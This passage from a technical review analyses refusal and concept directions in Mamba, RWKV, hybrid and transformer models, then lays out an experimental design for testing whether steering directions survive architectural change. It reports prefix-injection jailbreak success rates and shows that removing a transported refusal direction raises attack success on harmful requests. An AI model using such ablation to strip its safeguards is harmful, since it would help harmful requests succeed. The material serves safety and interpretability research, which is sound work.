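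This doesn't test a concept direction, because the procedure never contrasts text that has a property with text that lacks it. Multiplying some entries by more than others also rotates the activation instead of shifting it along a chosen v. The controls still show how much damage an arbitrary change in one layer can do. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the unmodified model scored 72.5 per cent. Scaling randomly chosen activations in the same layer lowered the score to 67.0, and scaling those with the highest variance lowered it to 33.5. Scaling the chosen set left it at 72.5, which is hard to reconcile with the gain on IFEval that Mohan and colleagues report elsewhere.

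### Reading harm inside a Mamba block

Bosco and Srinivasan published a much larger test in September 2026. They studied Falcon-Mamba-7B in most detail and compared it with Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, RWKV-6 and Zamba2. They began by asking where in a Mamba block a linear probe could separate harmful from harmless prompts. On their matched hand-written prompts, the probes scored as follows:

| Component | AUROC |
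|---|---|
| Step size Δ | 0.95 |
| Input selection B | 0.79 |
| Readout selection C | 0.78 |
| Block output | 0.99 |

Harm was also readable from the step size in five base Mamba models of 130 million to 7 billion parameters, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.99.

Mamba's step size, Δ, contains information about harm, but the model doesn't need that information to refuse. Bosco and Srinivasan tested whether Mamba detects harm through Δ, perhaps by writing harmful content into the state more strongly. They replaced Δ with a constant average, so that it no longer depended on the input. A probe at the block output still detected harm perfectly, and the model refused 23 of 24 harmful requests, compared with 22 before the change. The test was small, but a real dependence on Δ should have produced a large drop.

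In Codestral-Mamba-7B, a code model, a probe also separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 1.00, but adding the difference of means never produced a refusal while the text remained coherent. The reason was simpler in this case, as the model had received little safety training and rarely refused anything. Someone who tested Mamba-2 only on this model might have concluded that refusal directions don't survive in that architecture.

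### Adding the direction

Adding the refusal direction had a clear effect in the models that do refuse. Bosco and Srinivasan tested it against prefix injection, a common jailbreak, and added the direction only when a separate detector had flagged the prompt. They measured attack success, the share of harmful requests for which a judge model rated the answer unsafe.

| Model and write site | Attack success before | After adding the direction |
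|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, block output | 98.0% | 5.0% |
| Mistral-7B, attention output | 98.0% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, attention output | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| RWKV-6, time-mix output | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Zamba2, attention output | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Zamba2, Mamba output | 31.7% | 5.0% |

All of the selectivity comes from the detector. Adding the direction on every prompt in Falcon-Mamba raised the refusal rate for harmless requests that merely sounded harmful from 12 to 86 per cent. Refusals of such requests also rose in the transformers that Joad and colleagues steered.

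These results also depend on short answers, because the tests stopped after 64 tokens. When Bosco and Srinivasan let Falcon-Mamba write 256 tokens at the same strength, attack success rose from 5.0 to 17.5 per cent, and only 10.5 per cent of the outputs were still coherent. They found no strength at which the longer outputs were both coherent and safer. A constant push can evidently start a refusal in this model but not sustain it, so results from 64-token outputs may make the direction look more useful than it is.

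### Carrying a direction from Llama to Mamba

For the claim that the models share a representation of refusal, Bosco and Srinivasan needed a transport map. They used a rotation, fitted to the activations aᵢ in Llama and cᵢ in Falcon-Mamba on the same prompts. The best rotation R minimises

Σ ‖R aᵢ − cᵢ‖², subject to RᵀR = I

They argue that a rotation is a stricter test than a general matrix because it can turn the space but not stretch it. A general matrix had proved unreliable because it mapped even a random Llama direction to one whose cosine with the target model's refusal direction reached 0.515 in some pairs.

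After they put every entry on a common scale, the rotated Llama direction had a cosine of 0.998 with Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction, compared with 0.01 without a map. As a causal test, they then removed the transported direction from the target model and compared the result with removing a random direction passed through the same map.

| Target and site | Unmodified | Transported direction removed | Random direction removed |
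|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, block output | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6, time-mix output | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba output | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention output | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

The figures are attack success on plain harmful requests. In Falcon-Mamba, the model's own direction gave 41.5 per cent, the transported direction had about the same effect, and the random direction had no effect. The result for Zamba2's attention output is inconclusive because the confidence intervals overlap.

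The gap between removing the transported direction and removing a random one is much less convincing for RWKV-6 than for Falcon-Mamba. In RWKV-6, removing a random direction raised attack success tenfold, so the site is sensitive to almost any disturbance. The gap of 22 percentage points was consistent over three random seeds, but its size depends on who scores the answers. It was far larger on the few answers that two human raters labelled the same way, with attack success at 60.7 per cent for the transported direction (28 answers) and 5.9 per cent for the random one (17 answers). There is also only one safety-tuned RWKV-6 model to test.

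### Does the rotation show a shared representation?

This argument is weakest in its choice of prompts for fitting the map. Bosco and Srinivasan used a few hundred prompts that included both harmful and harmless requests. A rotation preserves lengths, so minimising the squared distance is the same as maximising the sum of (R aᵢ) · cᵢ over the prompts. The features that most strongly distinguish the prompts in both models dominate this sum.

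The same thing would happen with a harmless contrast. Suppose half the prompts are French and half English, and that in each model French prompts score +3 and English ones −3 along that model's language direction. Each prompt contributes 9 to the sum if R turns one language direction onto the other, but these components contribute nothing if R leaves the directions perpendicular. Any unit vector can be rotated onto any other, so the best rotation will align the two directions even if the models have nothing else in common.

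A rotation of this size is also quite flexible. In 4,096 dimensions it has about 8.4 million free parameters, while 250 pairs of activations supply only about a million numbers to fit. A cosine of 0.998 therefore shows that both models separate the two classes of prompt along some direction, but it is much weaker evidence that the rest of the space corresponds.

In one of several controls, Bosco and Srinivasan fitted the rotation on mismatched pairs, with a different prompt in each model, and a transported harm probe fell to an AUROC of 0.33. This rules out the possibility that any rotation would have worked. However, random mismatching also pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones, which destroys the contrast that might have driven the alignment. The control would therefore fail whether the alignment depended on that contrast alone or on other correspondences between the prompts. Mismatching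 prompts only within each class would be more informative, because it would keep the contrast and remove the other correspondences.

They also left out one category of harm at a time, fitted the rotation and the probes on the other seven, and tested on the one left out. The transported probe and Falcon-Mamba's own probe both averaged an AUROC of 0.95, and both did badly on discrimination (0.75 and 0.78). Their scores across the eight categories had a correlation of 0.99. Bosco and Srinivasan take this as proof that the rotation did more than find the target's own axis, since a map that only found that axis "would not know which categories are hard for the target".

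That conclusion doesn't follow. If the rotation maps Llama's probe onto Falcon-Mamba's own probe, the two are nearly the same vector. They score the same activations, so they will succeed and fail on the same categories. Alignment by construction would therefore produce this close tracking. The test does show that the shared axis generalises to kinds of harm not used to fit it, which would be unlikely if the axis were based on a few accidental features of the prompts.

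The removal test has a similar limitation. The transported direction has a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the native one, so removing it mostly repeats the native test. The result is good evidence that a difference-of-means direction controls refusal in Falcon-Mamba, but it adds little to the case that Llama and Falcon-Mamba represent refusal in the same way.

An experiment with few labels gives stronger evidence for sharing. Bosco and Srinivasan used between 4 and 64 labelled prompts in Falcon-Mamba, either to compute a difference of means directly or to fit a general linear map that transports a direction estimated in Llama from many more labels. On a category of harm that the labels didn't cover, the transported direction's AUROC was 0.032 to 0.046 higher than the direct estimate's for every number of labels tested. With 64 labels and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the transported direction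 caught 74.2 per cent of harmful prompts, compared with 62.8 per cent for the direct estimate.

Their formula for the map makes the transported direction a weighted sum of the labelled prompts' activations in Falcon-Mamba:

Wv = k₁c₁ + k₂c₂ + … 

where the weights k come from Llama. A difference of means is also a weighted sum of these activations, but it gives every prompt in a class the same weight. The gain therefore suggests that Llama's activations contain information about which prompts matter most, and that this information is useful in a Mamba model. Part of the gain might come from the regularised fit instead, which a comparison with a regularised probe trained in Falcon-Mamba would reveal.

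Together, the controls support a modest version of the claim, that transformers and state-space models both separate harmful from harmless requests along an axis that generalises and influences refusal. A map fitted on neutral text would make it easier to judge whether more of their geometry corresponds. All of this evidence comes from a single preprint, and Bosco and Srinivasan plan to release its code on publication.

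### Where to estimate the direction and where to add it

Their other main finding is that a direction estimated at the write site, which is a block's output before it is added to the residual stream, controlled refusal, whereas one estimated from the residual stream usually made the text break down. This comparison is flawed if each direction is also added where it was estimated, because a vector scaled to the local activations would be much larger in the residual stream. Typical activations there are 7.8 times as long as those at the write site in Falcon-Mamba and 27.9 times as long in Mistral.

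The matched-magnitude control removes this difference. In it, Bosco and Srinivasan fixed the absolute size of the push and varied where they estimated the direction and where they added it. The figures are again attack success under prefix injection, so a lower figure means the direction induced more refusals.

| Direction estimated at | Added at | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| write site | write site | 6.0% | 15.0% |
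| write site | residual stream | 6.0% | 23.0% |
| residual stream | residual stream | 100.0% | 48.0% |

They conclude that the place where one estimates the direction matters and the place where one adds it doesn't. The second half of this is less of a discovery than it sounds. A Mamba block adds its whole output to the residual stream, so

x + (F(x) + αv) = (x + F(x)) + αv

and the two interventions are the same calculation. The identical 6.0 per cent figures had to come out that way, as Bosco and Srinivasan acknowledge. In Mistral the interventions differ slightly, because the feed-forward block in the same layer receives a vector added at the attention output but not one added after the layer. With 100 prompts per condition, the gap between 15.0 and 23.0 per cent could be chance, but the data also allow a real difference of up to about 19 points. At other strengths, the two sites in Mistral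 sometimes did give different results.

Where the direction comes from has a much larger effect. This may be because the residual stream contains everything the earlier blocks have written, so a difference of means there picks up more than refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan also computed the direction that a role-play jailbreak adds to a prompt in Mistral. Its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.74 in the residual stream and −0.11 at the attention output. Steering along the residual-stream estimate would therefore also push the model towards the role-play persona, while the attention-output estimate separates the two.

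The write site can be the output of a component that does not mix tokens. In Mistral, a direction from the output of the feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately, reduced attack success from 100 per cent to 0, and the text stayed coherent. In Falcon-Mamba, a direction from the term D u(t) alone reduced attack success to 17.5 per cent, though refusals of harmless requests rose from 13.3 to 43.3 per cent. The Falcon-Mamba experiment bypasses only the recurrent state, because u(t) has already passed through the short convolution, which mixes nearby tokens. Bosco and Srinivasan nevertheless describe D u(t) as free of information from other tokens.

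### Why residual estimates worked before

Residual estimates failed in the 2026 study but succeeded in many earlier ones. Arditi and colleagues took their directions from the residual stream in all 13 of their transformers, and Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose did so in ten models, including an RWKV model. Two of the transformers in the 2026 study, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, are close relatives of models in which residual directions had worked, so the different results are probably due to the procedure.

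The earlier teams read the activations at a single token near the end of the prompt and chose one layer by its effect on behaviour. Bosco and Srinivasan averaged activations over the prompt's tokens, which brings in more of its topic and style, and in most tests they added a direction at several layers at once, eight in Falcon-Mamba and Mistral. Adding at several layers matters more for directions estimated from the residual stream, because the stream changes gradually, so directions from nearby layers should be similar and the pushes along them add up. Eight identical pushes of size α add up to 8α, while eight perpendicular ones, which are closer to what separate blocks might write, add up to only √8 α, or about 2.8α. The matched-magnitude control equalised the size of the push at each layer, so the total could still have been much larger for the residual estimate.

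Their results at lower strengths partly fit this explanation. At half the strength used in the control, one test of the residual estimate in Falcon-Mamba gave an attack success of 41.0 per cent instead of 100. In Llama, they added each kind of direction to the residual stream at 5 per cent of the stream's typical length. Attack success fell from 11 of 40 prompts to 3 with the residual estimate and to 8 with the write-site estimate, and all the text was coherent. Forty prompts are too few to rank the two estimates, but the results show that a residual estimate can work in Llama when the added vector is small enough.

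Zamba2 had an especially narrow range of effective strengths. A push of 20 per cent of the stream's typical length reduced attack success from 36.7 to 1.7 per cent, while a push of 30 per cent raised it to 88.3 per cent, and the text was coherent in both cases. Testing only the larger push would have suggested that the direction worked backwards. In RWKV-6, pushing the residual stream had no real effect on refusal at any strength, even four times the stream's typical length, but a much smaller push at the time-mix output did. This is the best evidence for a difference that strength alone can't explain.

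The write site is therefore a sensible first place to estimate a direction in an unfamiliar architecture, and a failed residual estimate means little until someone has tried weaker steering at a single layer. The advice about where to add the direction is harder to apply to multi-stream models, because the write map can spread a block's output unevenly over the streams. Adding αv to that output then differs from adding it to a single stream.

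## Designing a test that isolates the architecture

Most tests on recurrent and hybrid models compared models that also differed in training data or safety training, and even the best-matched pair differed in both recurrence and convolution. A fairer test changes only the architecture, searches equally hard for directions in each model, and accounts for how much directions vary even when the architecture stays the same. The steps below are in the order a researcher would take them. Most of the choices are best written down before any results are in, because it is easy to adjust them afterwards to fit the results.

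### Step 1: State the claim and the margin

Claims about readability, control, transfer and recipe need different evidence, so the researcher should first say which kind the test is about. A claim about control might be that a newly estimated difference-of-means direction in a four-stream model changes sentiment about as much as one estimated in a matched single-stream model.

"About as much" has to be defined in advance as a numerical margin, and the result supports survival only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below it. Finding no significant difference between two models doesn't show that they are alike, because a small test will often find none. With a margin of 10 percentage points, a loss of 3 points would just pass if its interval ran from −3 to 9, but would be inconclusive if it ran from −12 to 18.

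The best way to set the margin is to measure how much the steering effect differs between two models with the same architecture and different random seeds. If retraining an ordinary transformer changes the effect by 5 points, a 5-point loss in a four-stream model is little cause for concern.

### Step 2: Find or train matched models

The ideal test uses four kinds of model:

| | No short filters | Short filters |
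|---|---|---|
| **One stream** | ordinary | filters only |
| **Four streams** | streams only | both |

All four need the same data, data order, tokeniser, size, position encoding and post-training. Comparing only the ordinary model with the one that has both changes would leave the cause of any difference unknown. With all four, a researcher can also calculate the interaction, which shows whether the two changes together do more than the sum of each alone:

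interaction = both − filters only − streams only + ordinary

Each design also needs several seeds, preferably at least three.

A small version of this grid is affordable. Allen-Zhu estimates that training takes about 5,200 GPU-hours per billion parameters per trillion tokens, and that training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens costs roughly $100,000. At those rates, training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens would cost about $1,700. Training four designs with three seeds each would cost about $20,000, before any overhead from the extra streams.

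At that scale, most architectures in his earlier study had nearly the same benchmark scores, so a difference in steering is less likely to come from one model being more capable. But short training may be misleading about how large models use their streams, because mixing between streams grew slowly with training in the small models Alimaskina and colleagues studied.

No released set of models fills the whole grid, but a few nearly fill part of it. The Canon pairs are the best match for testing filters. Allen-Zhu trained each design at two learning rates, so the difference between the two ordinary models in a setting is a rough estimate of normal variation. That estimate is probably too low, because the two models share a seed and data order.

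*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid based on Olmo 3 7B, an open transformer. In three quarters of the layers, Gated DeltaNet replaces attention that covered only a window of recent tokens. The two models' pretraining is closely matched, although the hybrid has 30 heads instead of 32 and 7.0 billion parameters instead of 6.8 billion. Later stages differ more, because Merrill and colleagues used a different selection of mid-training data for the hybrid, doubled the batch size, and removed rotary position encoding when they extended the context. The checkpoints from the end of pretraining therefore make the cleanest comparison for harmless concepts. Testing refusal would require the post-trained versions, which used the same post-training recipe but inherited the earlier differences.

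In *mHC-SSM*, Mutlu, Doğan and Tuncer (2026) trained a single-stream state-space model and a multi-stream version with identical settings. Both contain a short convolution, so they are small versions of the models in the grid's right-hand column. However, they were trained on WikiText-2, a very small collection of articles, and reached perplexities of 573 and 515. This means they are about as uncertain of the next word as if they were choosing among 500 equally likely ones, so they may not have learned many concepts worth testing.

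| Models | Intended difference | Other differences or limits | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canon pairs, 1.3 to 8 billion parameters | short filters | position encoding; base models only | filters and harmless concepts |
| Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B | recurrence, with the short convolution that Gated DeltaNet normally has | heads, size, later training stages | hybrids, including refusal |
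| Peng and colleagues' mHC model, 781 million parameters | four streams | no matched single-stream model; weak factual recall | changing maps and streams within a model |
| mHC-SSM | several streams | tiny; read and write weights don't depend on the token | checking code and calculations |

GPT-2 Large is close in size to the model Peng and colleagues trained, but it isn't a suitable comparison model because its training data and optimiser were different.

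### Step 3: Where no pair exists, change one trained model

DeepSeek-V4-Flash has no otherwise identical single-stream version to compare it with. A researcher can instead change one component of the trained model, re-estimate the direction and repeat the steering test.

| Change | What it removes | If steering weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Set mixers to the identity | exchange between streams on the skip path | the push may need to spread to other streams |
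| Fix mixers at their averages | variation in mixing between tokens | the push may depend on token-specific mixing |
| Freeze all maps at their unsteered values | the maps' response to the push | the push may work partly by changing how blocks read and write |
| Set filter weights for earlier tokens to zero | the short route between tokens | the push may work partly through neighbouring tokens |

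Freezing the maps is harder when the model generates text, because steered and unsteered runs soon produce different words. Peng and colleagues, whose text stayed the same, could reuse stored maps. One solution is to run the model twice for each new token. The first run is unsteered and supplies the maps for the text so far, and the second applies the steering with those maps held fixed.

Any change to a trained model can also damage it, so the researcher needs to measure general quality before steering. Zhao and colleagues used perplexity on 256 passages of web text and the average score on six benchmarks. Both measures are necessary, because when they set every mixer in DeepSeek-V4-Flash to the identity, the average benchmark score fell by only 3.3 points, from 84.2 to 80.9, while perplexity rose by 42 per cent.

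When they changed only the mixers in the second half of the network, the average score hardly moved. But those mixers were already close to the identity, so a steering test there would also reveal little about mixing. The early mixers are more informative and more dangerous to remove. A gradual change helps with this:

H′ = (1 − λ) Hres + λI

Raising λ from 0 to 1 gradually removes the exchange. The rows and columns of H′ still sum to one, because those of Hres and I do. The researcher can plot the steering effect against perplexity and compare it with a control, in which random noise in the activations raises perplexity by the same amount. If steering weakens equally in both, the cause is probably general damage to the model.

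The same caution applies to the filters, because setting their weights for earlier tokens to zero disrupts how the model processes all text. Subtracting only the copies of the push that the filters carry to the next tokens, as in tap patching, disrupts the model less.

Since none of these changes shows what the model would have learned without the component, matched pairs remain the better test where they exist.

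### Step 4: Use several concepts, and score free text

Refusal depends heavily on post-training, so it is a poor choice for the only concept in a test. Adding other concepts helps only if the researcher steers them. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relation between how well steering worked and how far apart a vector's positive and negative examples were.

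The concepts should differ in how widely they are spread over the text. French shows up in almost every word, tense mostly in verbs, and sentiment often in one or two adjectives. If a short filter moves information by a token, the results for tense and sentiment should depend more on the chosen position than the results for French. The set can also include refusal, to test adding a direction on harmless requests.

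Each concept needs to be tested in both directions, since one may be easier to steer than the other. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) used a vector from calm to stormy writing, based on passages at opposite ends of the Beaufort wind scale. Turning a calm passage stormy was easy, but turning a stormy one calm was harder. These results may not hold for new material, because the opening passages came from the same pools used to build the vector. A fair comparison of architectures should use openings from other sources.

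It is also safer to score text the model writes freely than multiple-choice answers. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built directions from questions about whether a behaviour was taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. A always stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then kept each direction fixed and changed which letter stood for which answer.

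With A for normal, B for expected and C for taboo, the push still favoured the original letters, by 3.07 on a log-likelihood scale, and moved the models 0.97 away from the intended meaning. On another dataset of social judgements, the push followed the meaning more than the letter. Even so, a direction could appear to survive a change of architecture only because the new model still has a direction for the letter C.

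### Step 5: Search both models equally

The researcher should try the same layers, token positions and kinds of site in both models. Block inputs and outputs have the same meaning in each. In the four-stream model, the researcher should also try individual streams, their average, and adding the same vector to every stream, since the old site may be the wrong one for that model.

However, a longer search is more likely to find a candidate that scores well by luck. With 32 validation prompts and a true success rate of 50 per cent, the standard error is 8.8 points. The best of 100 useless, independent candidates will typically score about 22 points above its true rate, and the best of 400 about 26 points above. Real candidates overlap, so the bias should be smaller, but the researcher still tests the chosen candidate in each model once on new prompts.

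Choosing sites by AUROC could make the comparison unfair, because the best site for reading a concept may not be the best for steering it. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) measures reading and steering separately for vectors in individual attention heads. It also tries positive steering strengths to promote a concept and negative ones to suppress it, which is worth doing in both architectures.

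The number of prompts matters just as much. If activations have 4,096 entries, each with independent noise of variance 1, and the true difference between the classes has length 8, then the variance τ in the noise floor formula is 4,096 and ‖r‖² is 64. The expected cosine between two independent estimates is about 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 with 128 prompts per class, and 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 with 512.

| Prompts per class | Cosine between two estimates | Cosine with the true direction | AUROC on new prompts |
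|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| 128 | 0.50 | 0.71 | above 0.99 |
| 512 | 0.80 | 0.89 | above 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 0.94 | 0.97 | above 0.99 |

A direction can classify new prompts almost perfectly and still be a poor estimate of the true direction. With 32 prompts, less than half of a push along the estimated direction goes along the true one. Comparing two architectures with so few prompts could give a cosine of 0.2 even if both use exactly the same direction.

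Multiple streams can lower this noise floor further. If only one of four streams contains the concept and their noise is independent, the cosine for 128 prompts falls from 0.5 in that stream to 0.2 in either the concatenation or the average. If all four contain it along the same vector, the cosine is 0.5 for the concatenation and 0.8 for the average. These figures are only illustrative, because noise in real streams is probably correlated. Since the floor can differ between sites, a researcher needs to measure it separately at each one.

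Comparing the directions from two halves of the prompts gives the floor for half the sample size. If their cosine is f, directions from two independent full-size samples would have a cosine of about 2f / (1 + f), so 0.5 between halves becomes about 0.67 for the full sample. Dividing the observed cosine between two models' directions by √(f₁f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the models' full-sample floors, roughly corrects for noise. With floors of 0.5 and 0.8, an observed cosine of 0.45 becomes 0.45 / 0.63 = 0.71.

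Comparisons between layers also need care. Nguyen and colleagues compare directions from different layers because an additive residual stream puts those directions in a shared space. The same reasoning applies to the streams in mHC, whose mixers don't rotate vectors, but not to the block inputs in a model with Gated Residual.

### Step 6: Fit transport maps on neutral text

Separately trained models need a transport map, and the text used to fit it should be unrelated to the contrast being tested. If that text were half positive and half negative reviews, for example, the models' sentiment directions would align largely because of the fitting. The varied instructions that Sudakov and colleagues used are a safer choice.

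Neutral text must still contain some natural variation in sentiment. A quick check is to compare the variance of v · x on the neutral passages with its variance on the sentiment prompts. If the neutral variance is far smaller, the researcher needs a larger or more varied collection, but not one balanced by class.

Fitting the map also requires enough text. A general map between two spaces of 4,096 dimensions has 16.8 million entries, but 1,000 prompts with one vector each supply only 4.1 million numbers. Matched models usually share a tokeniser, so the researcher can pair the vectors at every token instead. A thousand passages of 100 tokens supply 410 million numbers, although neighbouring tokens are partly redundant.

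For a four-stream model, the simplest option is to map the ordinary model's block inputs to the four-stream model's block inputs, since both have d entries. The researcher can then add the mapped direction equally to all four streams. Fitting the same kind of map between two ordinary models with different seeds shows how much the mapping loses even when the architecture is the same.

### Step 7: Compare effects of equal size

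Adding a vector of the same length to two models doesn't guarantee an equal push. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* divides the effect on the next-word scores into a part from the added vector, αv, persisting to the output and a remainder. With several streams, even the first part depends on how the model merges them at the end. It is better to scale the push in each model to the typical length of the vectors its later blocks receive.

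The best steering strength also has to leave the text coherent. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 responses passed a coherence check at strength 1, but only 63 passed at strength 3 and only 4 at strength 5. A score that counted only coherent examples of the target behaviour was low at both ends of the range, because weak steering had little effect and strong steering made the text incoherent.

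A second comparison, at equal coherence, accounts for the possibility that one model is more fragile than the other. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) searches for the steering strength at which the average coherence score is 80 and interpolates between the two nearest results. For example, if one strength gives a coherence of 84 and an effect of 40 points, and a slightly higher one gives a coherence of 76 and an effect of 50 points, the estimated effect at 80 is 45 points.

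Random directions show how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered stories written by an OLMo model towards or away from social events. At a strength of 16, a random direction alone lowered the share of social events by 6.6 points. This changes which way the steering seems to work better:

| Compared with | Steering towards social events | Steering away from them |
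|---|---|---|
| the random direction | +23.7 points | −17.8 points |
| no steering (by subtraction) | +17.1 points | −24.4 points |

The results should therefore include both comparisons. One random direction is also too few to represent the rest, as *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* acknowledges. Gao and colleagues averaged five of equal length. If the real direction had no special effect, it would still have a 1 in 6 chance of beating all five. With nineteen random directions, that chance falls to 1 in 20.

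Vectors computed from shuffled labels are a stricter control. When there are several streams, keeping v fixed and shuffling its coefficients across them also helps, because this tests the choice of streams separately from the choice of direction.

Several judges should decide whether the text has changed. Gao and colleagues had three AI judges score 918 free-text answers and took the median for each. Two people who didn't know which condition each answer came from checked 180 of them, and a third settled disagreements. In a comparison of architectures, people should check enough text from every model to show whether the AI judges make more mistakes on one of them. The researcher can combine the scores for concept, fluency and relevance with a harmonic mean, as AxBench does. Fluent text that expresses the concept but ignores the question might score 2, 2 and 0, which gives a harmonic mean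 of 0 but an ordinary average of 1.33.

Finally, a rate needs an interval. The Wilson interval for an observed rate p among n answers is

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. If 70 of 100 continuations are positive, the centre is 0.693 and the half-width is 0.088, so the interval runs from 60 to 78 per cent. The formula also works at the extremes, where simpler ones fail. For 0 out of 100, it gives 0 to 3.7 per cent.

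A comparison between models is less precise still. Suppose steering changes 45 of 100 continuations from non-positive to positive and 5 from positive to non-positive. The net gain is 40 points, give or take 11. The difference between two models with similar results has a margin of about 16 points, so a test with 100 prompts could easily miss a 10-point drop, which is a quarter of the steering effect. Using 400 prompts would reduce the margin to 8 points.

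### From results to a verdict

Whether a direction survives depends on the pattern across all these measurements.

| Pattern of results | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The old recipe reads and controls the concept as well as in the matched model | The direction and the recipe both survive |
| The old recipe fails, but another stream, token or site works | Failure only at the old site |
| The mapped direction fails, but a new estimate works | Works only after re-estimation; compare the loss with that between seeds |
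| The concept is readable, and an optimised vector controls it, but a difference of means doesn't | Control survives, but this way of finding the vector doesn't |
| The concept is readable, but no vector controls it, while the matched model can be steered | Readable but not controlling |
| The model's text shows the concept, but no probe beats shuffled labels | No linear direction found |
| The loss and its interval lie within the margin | No important effect of the architecture |
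| Each change alone is harmless, but the two together are not | The combination weakens the direction |
| The model seldom shows the behaviour without steering | Inconclusive, because training may be the cause |
| The concept appears only when the text breaks down | Inconclusive, because the push may be damaging the model |
| The test also fails in the ordinary model | The test doesn't work |

### A complete invented example

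The following numbers are invented. A team trains three models for each cell of the two-by-two grid, tests positive sentiment on 400 new prompts per model, and sets a margin of 10 points. The old recipe uses stream 0, the last token and the layer that worked best in the ordinary model. Gains are in net percentage points at equal coherence.

| Measurement | Ordinary | Filters only | Streams only | Both |
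|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on new prompts | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cosine between half-sample estimates | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Gain with the old recipe | 42 | 39 | 12 | 9 |
| Gain after the full search | 43 | 42 | 40 | 26 |
| Gain with a direction mapped from an ordinary model | 36 | 34 | 32 | 20 |
| Average gain from 19 random directions | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

For the ordinary models, the mapped direction comes from a different seed. The standard deviation across seeds is 3 points, so the difference between two columns has a margin of error of about 6 points.

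Sentiment is readable in every model and the noise floors are similar, so poor estimates don't explain the differences in steering. With filters only, the loss after a full search is 1 point, with an interval from −5 to 7, so steering still works, and it also works with the old recipe.

With streams only, the old recipe gives 12 points and the full search gives 40. The loss under the full search is 3 points, with an interval from −3 to 9, which is also within the margin. The failure is limited to the old site, but someone who ran only the old script would have reported that four streams destroy the sentiment direction.

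The models with both changes lose 17 points (interval 11 to 23) even after a full search. The interaction is 26 − 42 − 40 + 43 = −13 points, give or take 8, so combining the changes weakens control by more than the sum of their separate effects. The mapped direction keeps 77 per cent of the native effect, compared with 84 per cent between seeds of the ordinary model, so the map isn't the problem.

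The team then intervenes inside these models. Subtracting the filters' copies of the push raises the gain from 26 to 36 points, and freezing the maps raises it to 37. In the models that have streams but no filters, freezing the maps has no effect. These results fit an explanation in which the filters carry the push to the next tokens, the blocks there write something different into the streams, and later maps read less of the sentiment direction as a result.

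The other concepts help to test this explanation. The interaction is −15 points for past tense, which depends on single words, but only −3 for French. The team can't draw a conclusion about refusal. Without steering, the models with both changes refuse 30 per cent of harmful test requests, compared with about 80 per cent for the others, so post-training may have worked less well on them. The team would have to bring the four kinds of model to similar refusal rates and estimate the directions again.
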